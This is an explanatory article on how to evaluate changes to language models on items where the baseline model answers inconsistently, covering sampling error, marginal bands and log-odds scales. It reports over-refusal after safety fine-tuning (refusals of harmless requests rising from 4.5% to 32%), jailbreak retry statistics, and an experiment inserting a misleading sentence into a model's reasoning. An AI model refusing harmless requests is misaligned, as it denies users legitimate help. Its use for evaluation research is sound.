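# Evaluating AI interventions on cases where the unmodified model is undecided

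## What does it mean to test a model where it is undecided?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, keep changing them after the main training is over. They train a model further on examples of good behaviour, or add a sentence to the instructions it receives before every conversation. Researchers also use steering vectors, fixed lists of numbers that they add to the model's internal activity while it runs. Any such change is an *intervention*, and the model before the change is the *baseline model*. To find out what an intervention did, an evaluator runs both versions on the same test cases and compares the results. Each test case, such as a sum, a request for advice or a longer scenario, is an *item*.

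An evaluator can test an intervention on all items and compare the averages with and without it, or test it only on items where the unmodified model sometimes does the right thing and sometimes does not. Evaluators who choose the second option expect that if the intervention has an effect anywhere, it should have one on those items. The two options can give very different impressions of the same intervention, and both impressions can be accurate.

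A model can be undecided in this sense because its output depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and software then draws one of them, so two runs on an identical request may diverge after a few words and end in opposite answers. "Undecided" describes this spread of outputs and does not imply doubt or deliberation. Evaluators measure the spread by sending the same item many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counting the correct or desired responses. The share of such responses is the item's *solve rate*. An *undecided case* is an item with a solve rate near the middle, for example between 25% and 75%.

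The number of undecided items depends heavily on the test. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a set of 200 multiple-choice questions for models that operate a geochemistry simulator, one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answered 42 questions correctly in all four runs, 40 in none, and the other 118 in some runs but not others. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) found far less variation. It tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation sway the next one, using twelve models that judged code, forum comments and meals, with ten baseline runs per item. About 88% of the measurements came from model-item pairs whose baseline answers all agreed.

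The number of prompts on which a model appears undecided also depends on how many times each prompt is sampled. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, took 5,000 prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help and sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, 64 times on each. The model never gave a harmful response to 2,607 of them and always did so on 5, which leaves 2,388, or about half, with mixed results. That share overstates how often the model is undecided, because on half of the mixed prompts fewer than about one response in ten was harmful. With 64 samples, a prompt that draws a harmful response only 2% of the time will often count as mixed, even though the model is not undecided about it in any useful sense.

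### Three ways of choosing the cases

To find undecided cases, an evaluator can run the baseline model several times on every item and keep the items whose solve rate falls in a stated middle range, called a *marginal band*. For example, the band might contain the requests that the model handles properly in three to seven runs out of ten. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Phantom Gains* to find out whether a model that trains on its own solutions loses old abilities while it gains new ones. They ran the open model Qwen3-8B eight times on each of 10,999 problems, found 1,611 with a solve rate between 25% and 75%, and kept the 1,163 nearest the middle. Because these solve rates are in the middle, they have room to rise or fall. When Xu and colleagues measured again with 128 samples per problem, 711 of the problems had a solve rate of at least 50%, where the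 model had something to lose, and 452 had a lower rate, where it had something to gain.

A *hard subset* consists of items that one or more models fail, or that people judge difficult. For example, an evaluator could test this year's model on the requests that last year's model handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes such a test set, built around cases "in which our existing models were not yet giving ideal responses". OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, contains 80,000 prompts and a smaller selection that, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), remains challenging for strong models.

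Failure and indecision are easy to confuse, but they pick out different items. The 40 questions that GPT-5.1 never answered correctly belong in a hard subset but not in a marginal band, because the baseline model is consistent on them. An item with a solve rate of one half belongs in the band, but it enters a hard subset built from the model's own recorded failures only if the recorded attempt failed. Failures recorded from another model guarantee nothing about the baseline model's solve rates. Human judgement of difficulty is also a poor guide to where the model is undecided. The model under test gave the same answer in every baseline run on 79% of the cases that Temkit had marked as ambiguous.

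The remaining design keeps every item. The evaluator sorts the items into groups of similar difficulty, or *difficulty strata*, and reports a separate result for each group. For example, one figure might cover requests that the baseline model always handles properly, and another might cover requests that it handles properly half the time. Temkit also reported results this way. The models' verdicts shifted by an average of about 4 percentage points where the baseline answers had been unanimous, 9 points where they had been slightly split and 13.5 points where they had been strongly split.

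### What each design estimates

If *p* is the baseline solve rate on an item and *q* is the solve rate on the same item after the intervention, the effect on that item is *q* − *p*. Each design averages this difference over a different set of items.

Taken over the whole *target population*, meaning the full set of cases about which the evaluator wants to make a claim, the result is the average effect. Taken over a marginal band, it is the effect on undecided cases. Taken over a hard subset, it is the effect on failed cases, and here the evaluator also has to state which model failed and in how many attempts. Strata yield a list of effects, *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. Anyone who knows the share *w* of the population that each stratum makes up can put the list back together:

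average effect = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + …

The total effect doesn't determine the effect in each stratum, because many combinations of stratum effects give the same total. Calculating the total from one stratum's effect also requires knowing the effects in the others. Weighting Temkit's three groups by size gives a shift of about 5 points, which describes the unanimous cases fairly well but is misleading for cases where the baseline answers were strongly split.

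The experiments of Xu and colleagues show a sharper contrast for one of their interventions, STaR, in which a model generates solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. The average solve rate rose from 83.5% to 85.0% on 200 problems from a standard mathematics test, and from 55.0% to 60.6% on the marginal band. Each figure comes from its own training run, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but a reader who saw only one gain would form a quite different opinion of STaR depending on which it was.

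A set of difficult items can also mislead, by making training look harmless when the model had few correct answers to lose. Xu and colleagues also trained the model on 60 competition problems, treating the answer that most of its own attempts agreed on as correct. That answer was right only 26% to 30% of the time, and they had predicted that training on it would destroy abilities the model already had. They observed no such destruction. However, the baseline model could solve only 8 of the 60 problems, so it had little to lose, and the smallest loss the test could have detected was one problem in eight.

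A change can even have opposite effects on different groups. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two successive versions of the small model Llama 3 on 2,000 exam questions, with ten samples per question, and found an average gain of 1.6 points. But of the 187 questions that the older version had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, the newer version did reliably worse on 105 and reliably better on none. Cacioli had first removed the questions on which both versions scored exactly 0% or 100%. Some of the imbalance between losses and gains was inevitable because scores near the top of the scale have little room to rise, but the average gain still doesn't show these losses.

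### A thousand requests

To illustrate these differences, suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, some harmful and some harmless. A proper response refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one. The baseline model responds properly 99% of the time on 950 of the requests and half the time on the other 50.

| Requests | Baseline solve rate | Proper responses expected | Improper responses expected |
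|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | 99% | 940.5 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| All 1,000 | 96.55% | 965.5 | 34.5 |

The average solve rate is 96.55%, and the marginal band is the group of 50. An evaluator who instead runs every request once and keeps the failures should expect 34 or 35 items. About 25 will be undecided requests, and nine or ten will be requests that the model almost always solves but happened to fail. A hard subset built from one run therefore misses about half of the undecided cases, and more than a quarter of its items are not undecided.

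Now somebody proposes an intervention, perhaps a new instruction about how to treat dubious requests. What would an evaluator want to know about it?

Predicting how many users will receive an improper response requires the average over all 1,000, weighted by how often each kind of request arrives. A score on a collection of known failures can't provide this estimate. The GPT-5.6 card includes one alongside its hard set. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy.

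A researcher who wants to know whether the instruction changes the model's decisions will look first at the 50 cases that account for most of the improper responses but only a twentieth of the weight in the average. A team with a list of complaints will check whether the instruction resolves them. Someone should also check the other 950 cases, where the rate of proper responses can rise by at most one percentage point but could fall by 99. Interventions can do harm of this kind in practice. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the half of their mixed-result prompts that had most often drawn harmful responses, the success rate of attacks on a separate test fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. The attack results did not show that the model had also begun refusing more harmless requests. Its refusal rate rose from 4.5% to 32% on plainly harmless requests and from 22% to 84% on harmless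 requests that resembled attacks.

### Whether to select at all

One reason to select undecided cases is that an item every version of a model gets right, or every version gets wrong, cannot reveal an improvement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) places the useful part of a test near the limit of what current systems can do. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical model to put test items and AI models on one scale of difficulty and ability, and finds that the most informative safety items are close to the level of the typical model tested. OpenAI reported in the system card for its 2025 model GPT-5 that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the set no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. Undecided cases may also matter in themselves. Temkit gives the example of a code reviewer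 that handles obvious bugs well but becomes unreliable on borderline submissions, which are the ones that need a reviewer. Refusing a harmful request only half the time gives little protection, because the user can ask again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, for prompts that had drawn compliance at least once, the median number of attempts needed to get it was two.

One objection to selecting cases is that evaluators choose them by a noisy measurement. *The Instability of Safety* reports that a single run puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. Items picked for a bad result will also tend to do better the next time without any intervention, an effect known as regression to the mean. Xu and colleagues guarded against this by discarding the eight samples they had used for selection and measuring every problem again from scratch. Remeasurement does not address the other objection,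 that selected cases are unusual. Xu and colleagues warn that the losses they counted in their band are not a rate of forgetting for ordinary problems. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its hard set. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and adds that the scores on difficult conversations with teenagers do not estimate how often such failures occur in typical use. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, would prefer figures for real traffic in most categories, because it matters little that a determined user can extract a hateful statement so long as such statements stay rare in practice.

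## How can one tell that a model is undecided?

Repeated sampling gives only an estimate of an item's solve rate. Evaluators can also look for indecision by reading the probabilities that the model computes for its next word, asking the model how sure it is, or rewording the item to see whether the answer changes. These four measurements often disagree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares the first three on the same 1,000 questions per language.

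### Counting repeated answers

Suppose that the true rate on an item is *p* and that the evaluator takes *n* independent samples. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is about 18 percentage points with the eight samples Xu and colleagues used to select their mathematics problems, and about 4 points with the 128 they used to measure them again. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

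| Samples | Standard error at a true rate of 50% | Chance that an item with a true rate of 90% lands between 25% and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | 34% |
| 8 | 18 points | 19% |
| 10 | 16 points | 7% |
| 64 | 6 points | 0.04% |
| 128 | 4 points | below 0.001% |

The last column matters when decided items outnumber undecided ones. If 900 of 1,000 items have a true rate of 90% and the other 100 have a true rate of 50%, then with eight samples per item, about 168 of the 900 and 93 of the 100 will land in the band. The model usually solves nearly two-thirds of the items that appear undecided. Unanimous answers are also weak evidence that the model is decided. If the model gives some response 10% of the time, eight samples will miss it 43% of the time, and the formula, applied to the observed rate of 100%, will then give an error of zero.

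The spread also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 1, the software draws words with the probabilities that the model computed. At zero, it always takes the most likely word, so a one-word answer with a probability of 51% looks as settled as one with 99%. Even at zero, verdicts can still flip between runs of an unchanged model. A sensible choice for sampling is the temperature at which people will use the model.

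Sampling takes a lot of computation when answers are long. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, sampled ten responses to every prompt in a large test of science and mathematics questions. On the hardest set, models that write out their reasoning averaged 4,194 tokens (words or word fragments) per response, or about 42,000 tokens per prompt. Of the four methods they compared on these long answers, only agreement among the final answers gave confidence scores that matched how often the model was right. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, also found agreement the best guide. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved school mathematics problems, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one 89% of the time by agreement, 69% by token probability and 64% by stated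 confidence.

Both studies judge a method by whether it predicts correctness, not by whether it finds undecided items. A model that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten will mislead anyone who takes agreement for accuracy, but its agreement correctly shows that it is decided. For an evaluator looking for indecision, the bigger risk is that the software that groups free-form answers will create a false split, for example by counting "one half" and "0.5" as different answers.

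### Reading a probability, or asking for one

When the model has to answer with a single letter, the evaluator can read the probabilities of A and B directly, which avoids sampling error. According to *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), this takes no more compute than the answer itself, while asking the model to state its confidence takes 1.7 times as much and drawing four samples takes 4 times as much. However, some commercial services do not return token probabilities.

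Letter probabilities can also make a model look more decided than it is. Müller and colleagues found that many models, after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, put nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Their probabilities are therefore a poor guide to correctness. This is less of a problem for detecting indecision, because a model that assigns 99% to B will answer B about 99 times in 100 if it must reply with one letter. But it may be far less decided when it answers at length, as it does for most users.

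A model that reasons before answering forms its preference during the reasoning, so the probability of the final letter measures that preference only after the reasoning is done. Suppose a model reaches A in half of its samples and B in the other half, each time giving 99% probability to the letter it reached. Any single sample would look like a firm choice, even though the model splits evenly over repeated samples.

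The probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answer fixed and changed only the prompt used to compute the answer's token score. The average score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Some of that increase is expected, because an answer tends to score higher under the prompt that produced it, but most of it came from the change of instruction. Evaluators should therefore measure the probabilities with the exact prompt that the test will use.

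An evaluator can ask a model on any service to state its confidence as a percentage, but the percentages are crude. When Merdjanovska and colleagues had the open model Qwen3-32B label film-review sentences as positive or negative, it used only eight different confidence values, from 60% to 98%, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. Such scores are too coarse for an evaluator to select cases from a confidence range of any chosen width. Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) found in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* that token probabilities matched the share of correct answers on multiple-choice questions better than stated confidence did, though they compared only those two measures. Another drawback is that stated confidence concerns whether the answer is right, while the evaluator wants to know whether the model will repeat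 it on the next run.

### Changing the wording

A model may seem decided on an item under one wording but choose the opposite answer under another. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called MoralChoice to study this and other features of moral choices. They gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. They presented every scenario in six forms, combining three ways of asking with both orders of the actions. They sampled five or ten responses per form, so each model gave 30 or 60 responses per scenario.

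Scherrer and colleagues measured the spread of choices by entropy, which for two options runs from 0, when all answers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. An 80–20 split scores about 0.7. If the six forms count equally, the total divides exactly into two parts:

entropy of the pooled answers = average entropy within a form + disagreement between forms

A model that picks each action half the time in every form has all its entropy in the first part, within forms. A model that always picks whichever action comes first also ends at 50% overall, because each action comes first in half of the forms, but all its entropy is in the second part, between forms. Only the first model is undecided about the scenario. Patterns close to both appeared among the smallest models, which gave inconsistent answers even where the right action was obvious. Three small OpenAI models answered consistently within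 each form but differently between forms, while three from Google and the research group BigScience gave mixed answers within each form.

This division is imprecise in practice. With five samples, a model equally likely to choose either option has an average entropy of only 0.83 within a form, so some indecision is counted as sensitivity to wording. When a model gave no valid answer to a scenario in some form, Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50% probability for each option, so a refusal counts as an even split.

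Instructions about how to reply can matter as much as the question. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave current models matched pairs of planning tasks, where the model could act immediately in one task but first had to ask a question or propose a change to the constraints in the other. GPT-6-Astra judged both tasks correctly in 76.67% of pairs under the original instructions and in 98.33% when the prompt specified what the reply had to contain. The study measured correctness rather than whether answers varied when a question was repeated, but it suggests that cases selected as undecided under one reply format may not be undecided under another.

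### Why answers split

A model can split its answers because it lacks knowledge. Nan and colleagues asked a model which energy changes occur when someone switches on a battery-operated flashlight. In ten runs it answered "chemical, electrical, light" five times and "electrical, chemical, light" five times, apparently because it did not reliably treat a battery as a store of chemical energy. A split can also come from an ambiguous question. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model split between Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen. It had the facts, but both answers were correct because Meighen replaced Borden in July of that year.

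Nan and colleagues distinguished such cases by using a second model to identify the likely cause of the spread from the ten answers. They then clarified each question and sampled again. The spread shrank greatly where the identified cause was an unclear question and barely changed where it was a gap in knowledge. An evaluator could run the same check on a marginal band, but it would require a second round of sampling.

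Spread in a model's answers is an unreliable sign that the model lacks knowledge or that the question is vague. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested models on 539 questions, each written in three versions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers and one too vague to answer. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" makes a well-informed model look undecided, because either name is right. If *N* valid answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/*N*. When a question was vague, the models almost never asked for clarification. They settled on one reading and answered with apparent confidence, so their answers could agree even though the question had no definite answer.

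Missing information also doesn't always affect the decision. If the same apartment is best whatever a client's unstated preference is, an assistant can choose it without asking. In Li and colleagues' main test, 303 of GPT-6-Astra's 321 failed decisions were on tasks where it already had enough information to act.

Some splits in a model's answers would remain no matter how much information was added. People disagree about some questions, and a model's training text may contain both answers. A single case can also set two values against each other, so that even one person may hesitate, as when a dying patient asks a relative for help to end their life. A model's answers may or may not split in either situation.

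### A mathematics problem and a moral dilemma

A model that chooses one of two actions in a moral dilemma 50% of the time may not be making any errors, unlike a model that solves a mathematics problem 50% of the time. Raising the success rate on the mathematics problem to 80% is an improvement because it removes three-fifths of the errors. If an intervention makes the model choose one action in the dilemma 80% of the time, the change might be a welcome gain in consistency or a new bias, and the rates alone are not enough to tell which.

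A dilemma has a solve rate only once the evaluator has decided whether the model should choose one action reliably, lay out the case for both, or decline to choose, because each policy calls for a different response. Until then, the 50% measures only how often the model chooses each action. It identifies a case where the model could go either way, which may be all that a study of steering needs, but evaluators should not average it with the model's failures on arithmetic problems.

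When dilemmas have no correct answer, averaging the changes across them can also hide an intervention's effect. If an intervention makes an action 30 points more likely in one dilemma and 30 points less likely in another, the average change is zero. Researchers can avoid this by averaging the sizes of the changes, ignoring direction, but then random changes no longer cancel out and noise raises the average. If a model takes an action 50% of the time and the intervention has no effect, sampling it ten times before and ten times after will still show an average change of about 18 points.

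### Ambiguous for people, settled for the model

Scherrer and colleagues built the low-ambiguity and high-ambiguity groups in MoralChoice differently. For the low-ambiguity group, they had GPT-4 write 1,142 scenarios with one plainly better action, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of accelerating into them. They removed duplicates and incoherent cases, asked three paid annotators per scenario whether one action was clearly preferable, and kept the 687 for which a majority said yes. For the high-ambiguity group, they wrote 100 dilemmas by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate 2,000 more from these examples, and cut the result to 680 themselves.

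The researchers relied on their own judgement that the dilemmas in the second group were evenly balanced, without a vote by annotators. The descriptions in the second group are also more than twice as long, averaging 36 words compared with 15 in the first. A difference between the groups could therefore have causes other than ambiguity.

Most of the 28 models were more uncertain on the high-ambiguity scenarios. Seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had an average entropy of only about 0.7 there, which Scherrer and colleagues take as a sign of clear preferences in most cases. An 80–20 split on every scenario would give about that average, but so would even splits on 70% of the scenarios and unanimous answers on the rest. The preference is clear on some individual dilemmas, such as one in which a terminally ill mother asks for help to die, where GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM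 2 all leaned at least 75% towards refusing. The low-ambiguity label can be unreliable too, since in one such scenario at least seven models strongly preferred to fake a foul in a basketball game.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. The study took people's choices on 14 pairs of patients from earlier research and put each pair to each model 60 times at a temperature of 1. People chose the less popular patient in 17.31% of their answers. The models' rates ranged from 0.24% for Llama-3.3-70B (2 of 840 answers) to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

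The human figure measures the spread across many people, each of whom may be sure, while the model figure measures the spread across repeated runs of one system, so the two are not quite comparable. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that users would in practice query a single system repeatedly. Their other tests address more directly whether models are undecided in the cases where people disagree. On pairs of patients chosen because people disagree about them, most models often favoured the patient whom only a minority of people chose, and the researchers attribute this to stable priorities rather than noise.

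Individual hesitation is closer to what an evaluator means by an undecided case. The researchers tested for it by offering a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but the models rarely did. Replacing the coin with options such as "I need more information" made little difference for most models. Because choosing the coin is itself an answer, a model that chose it in all 60 runs would express indecision but show no spread in its answers.

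Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions, some of which were coin flips. The trained models began to choose the coin flip, but in more than 60% of the cases where they did, the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than three-quarters of the flips people made. Some mismatch is inevitable because two people facing the same pair of patients may disagree about whether to flip. Still, the training made the models express indecision more often without teaching them which cases make people hesitate.

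### Irrelevant details

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used both MoralChoice groups to test whether morally irrelevant details can change a model's choice. Before each scenario they placed a very short story, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Ten stories were pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly and averaged over both answer orders, so neither sampling noise nor a simple preference for the first option can explain the shifts they found.

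In the high-ambiguity scenarios, the probability of an action shifted by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Shaw and colleagues reported only the size of these shifts because neither direction counts as better. The largest shift in the low-ambiguity scenarios was bigger, with the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct becoming 29.69 points less likely to choose the better action after unpleasant stories than with no story.

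The mood of the story explains only part of that drop. In every model, the drop after an unpleasant story was at most about 9 points larger than after a neutral one, so a neutral story alone must have caused a drop of about 20 points in Llama. Most of the effect came from putting any story at all in front of the scenario. Shifts were also smaller in GPT-4.1, the one large commercial model in the test, and Shaw and colleagues leave open how far the results extend to more powerful systems. An instruction to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce the shifts, and in two model families it made them larger.

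The other models generally moved more in the high-ambiguity group, as expected if models are also undecided on the scenarios that people find hard. Llama-3.2-3B moved more in the low-ambiguity group, possibly because it was already unsure about those scenarios, as the smallest models in the original MoralChoice survey were. To check this, an evaluator would have to sort the scenarios by the model's own probabilities before any story was added, because the annotators' votes record only how clear the choice was to people.

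## Why do undecided cases move most under an intervention?

A short calculation explains why undecided cases tend to move most in percentage points. It also shows that a large gain on these cases is weak evidence that a technique acts on them in any special way.

### A constant push

The odds of an outcome with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a solve rate of 50% means odds of 1 to 1 and a rate of 99% means odds of 99 to 1. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no upper or lower limit.

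Suppose that an intervention adds the same amount, δ, to the log-odds of every item. This multiplies the odds by *e*^δ, and the new solve rate is

*q* = *pe*^δ / (1 − *p* + *pe*^δ)

To see which items move most, write the log-odds as *L*, so that *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*L*). The slope of *p* with respect to *L* is then *p*(1 − *p*), and for a small push

*q* − *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)δ

The factor *p*(1 − *p*), which test theorists also know as the Fisher information of an item, is 0.25 at a solve rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%. The same small push therefore moves an undecided item about 25 times as far as one of those settled items. With δ = 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, the exact results are:

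| Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Gain | Gain by the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 points | 1.0 points |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 points | 9.0 points |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 25.0 points |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 points | 9.0 points |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 points | 1.0 points |

The approximation gives the same gain at 10% and 90%, but the true gain is twice as large at 10%. The push moves an item at 10% towards 50%, where further push raises the probability more, and moves an item at 90% away from 50%.

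For the same reason, the item that gains most starts somewhat below 50%. With δ = 1, the largest gain is from 38% to 62%. With δ = 3, it is from 18% to 82%, a gain of 64 points, while an item at 50% gains only 45 points. So undecided items move most under weak and moderate interventions, but a strong intervention moves items that the model usually fails further than items on which it is evenly split.

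Log-odds are a natural scale for language models because a model computes a score for each possible next token, and at a temperature of 1 the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores. If each item is answered "yes" or "no", adding a fixed amount to the score for "yes" raises the log-odds of "yes" by that amount on every item. Real interventions may not shift every item equally. For example, a steering vector added halfway through the model passes through many more layers, and their effect on it depends on the request. A constant shift is still useful for comparison because it shows what the results would look like if a technique changed the log-odds equally on all items.

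In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, the baseline model responded properly 99% of the time on 950 requests and half the time on the other 50. A push of 1 adds 0.6 points on the 950 and 23.1 points on the 50, for an average gain of about 1.75 points. An evaluator who tested only the 50 could report a gain of 23 points, and one who tested all 1,000 could report a gain of less than 2, although the intervention applied the same push to every request.

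### When the model gives only one answer

Many tests record a single answer per item at temperature zero, so an intervention has a visible effect only if it changes which option is ahead. The *margin* is the current answer's lead, in log-odds, over the answer the intervention favours. The answer flips only if the intervention shifts the log-odds between the two by more than this margin.

With two options and a push of 1, an item flips only if the favoured answer started with a probability between 27% and 50%. An item at 26% rises to 49%, so the old answer is still the more likely one. An item at 51% already gives the favoured answer, so it can't flip. The number of flips therefore depends on how many items start in this range, and two test sets of equal average difficulty can give quite different counts.

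This also affects whether to select items the baseline model is undecided on or items it fails. In this kind of test, only items the baseline model got wrong can improve. A hard subset built from the baseline model's failures contains every item that can improve, along with items so firmly wrong that no moderate push will flip them. A marginal band also includes items just above the boundary, which can only get worse.

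### A larger gain without a special effect

Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one thing depends on another. A gain of 23 points on undecided requests and 0.6 on settled ones is an interaction between the intervention and the baseline solve rate. On the log-odds scale, both gains are exactly 1, so there is no interaction. Temkit measured larger shifts where the baseline answers were more split. A constant shift in log-odds would produce the same general pattern, so these results cannot show by themselves that split cases respond in a special way.

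Psychologists met this problem in memory research. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment that tests people's recall after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds under two conditions. Recall falls further in the second condition, and a researcher concludes that people forget faster there. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how the probability of recall relates to the quality of the information in memory, which nobody observes directly. Loftus drew four possible relations, all of them increasing. The second condition loses more information than the first under two of them, the same amount under another, and less under the last.

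*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 saves only about 14.

An interaction of this kind is *removable*, meaning that stretching the scale in some way makes it disappear, but a crossover interaction is not. If undecided items rise from 50% to 95% while settled ones rise from 90% to 92%, the first range contains the second, so the undecided items gain more on every scale that keeps the rates in order. The interaction is also not removable if the intervention raises one group and lowers the other, as some steering vectors do. In the example of the 1,000 requests, the ranges 50–73% and 99–99.6% don't overlap, so which group gains more depends on the scale.

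Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) state a related rule in *Buy three but get only two*. A comparison of two groups before and after a change contains three effects: the average change, the difference between the groups, and the interaction. The smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the example of the 1,000 requests, that is the interaction.

Researchers often overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and counted only four as nonremovable. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, some made-up results with a conclusion drawn from them, and asked whether they agreed with the conclusion. Four recognised that the interaction was removable.

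They also describe a borderline type, in which one group doesn't change at all. Stretching the scale can't turn a true zero into an effect, so an evaluator could safely conclude that "the intervention moved the undecided items and had no effect on the settled ones" if the effect on the settled items were shown to be zero. That is hard to show. An item at 99.9% that receives a push of 1 gains 0.06 percentage points, and an evaluator would need about 14,000 samples from each version of the model for that gain to be twice its standard error. With ten samples per item, a constant push will almost always look like no effect on settled items.

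Log-odds can also be the wrong scale. Suppose that a model must complete ten steps in a row to solve an item, and that an intervention halves its error rate at every step. An item with a 1% success rate rises to 13%, one at 50% rises to 71%, and one at 99% rises to 99.5%. The undecided item gains most in percentage points, but the log-odds gains are 2.7, 0.9 and 0.7, so on that scale the 1% item gains most. Only a scale based on errors per step would show that the intervention had the same effect on all three items.

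### When percentage points are the right scale

The probability of an improper response matters in itself to a chatbot operator because it affects how many users get one. If every such response does about the same harm, the benefit of an intervention is the number of requests multiplied by the change in percentage points, and converting that change to log-odds would only obscure the benefit. Loftus argued that a response probability is "not intrinsically interesting" and matters only for what it reflects about some underlying process. That is reasonable in memory research, where the number of words a volunteer recalls from a list matters little in itself.

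In the example of the 1,000 requests, the push prevents about 17.5 improper responses, 11.6 of them on the 50 undecided requests. Most of the benefit comes from undecided requests, whether or not the technique treats them specially. But a team that reports the percentage of failures removed would rank the settled requests first, because failures fall by 63% on those, from 9.5 to 3.5, and by 46% on the undecided ones, from 25 to about 13.5.

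So the choice of scale should depend on the claim. Percentage points are the right scale for a claim about how many people an intervention will affect. Showing that a technique works specifically on indecision requires either a crossover or an argument for a particular scale.

### An early measure of how easily context sways a model

The idea that models are easier to move where they have no firm answer is older than the current systems. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson et al., 2024) illustrates it with the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort". A model that has read about the two characters should still doubt that they are friends, but a model told that Susie hugged Alia has little other information about whether those two are friends.

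The researchers defined a *susceptibility* score, which measures how much a model's answers about an entity, such as a person or place, change on average when various statements precede the question. They computed it for Pythia, a family of small open models, on 122 kinds of question. For each kind, they used 50 real entities, 50 invented ones and 600 statements. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones on 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open-ended and 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also tended to be lower for entities that appeared more often with the answer in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

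The score is measured in nats, a unit of information, rather than in percentage points or log-odds, but it also depends on the starting rate. For a question with two answers, a small push of δ in log-odds changes the score by about ½*p*(1 − *p*)δ², which is largest at 50%. A push of 1 counts as 0.11 nats from a starting rate of 50% and as less than 0.003 from 99%. If the model's initial answers are more evenly spread for invented names than for real ones, the invented names will score as more susceptible even when a statement pushes equally hard on both. The finding supports the view that firm prior answers limit the visible effect of context, but it doesn't show whether the push itself is weaker.

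### One misleading sentence at different levels of confidence

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small text grid, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. At each step the model reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. The researchers cut the reasoning off partway, forced an immediate choice and read the probabilities of the four moves. They defined confidence as the probability, at the cut, of the move the model made when left to finish its reasoning.

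They took 240 such cuts, 40 from each of six ranges of confidence. To each they added a sentence in which the model appears to double-check the grid and declares that its second choice is the correct move. In 39 cases the model would have ended up making that move anyway, so the main analysis covers the other 201. The leading move switched to the suggested one in every case with confidence below 70%, in 92.5% of cases between 70% and 85%, in 90% between 85% and 95%, and in 62.5% at 95% or above.

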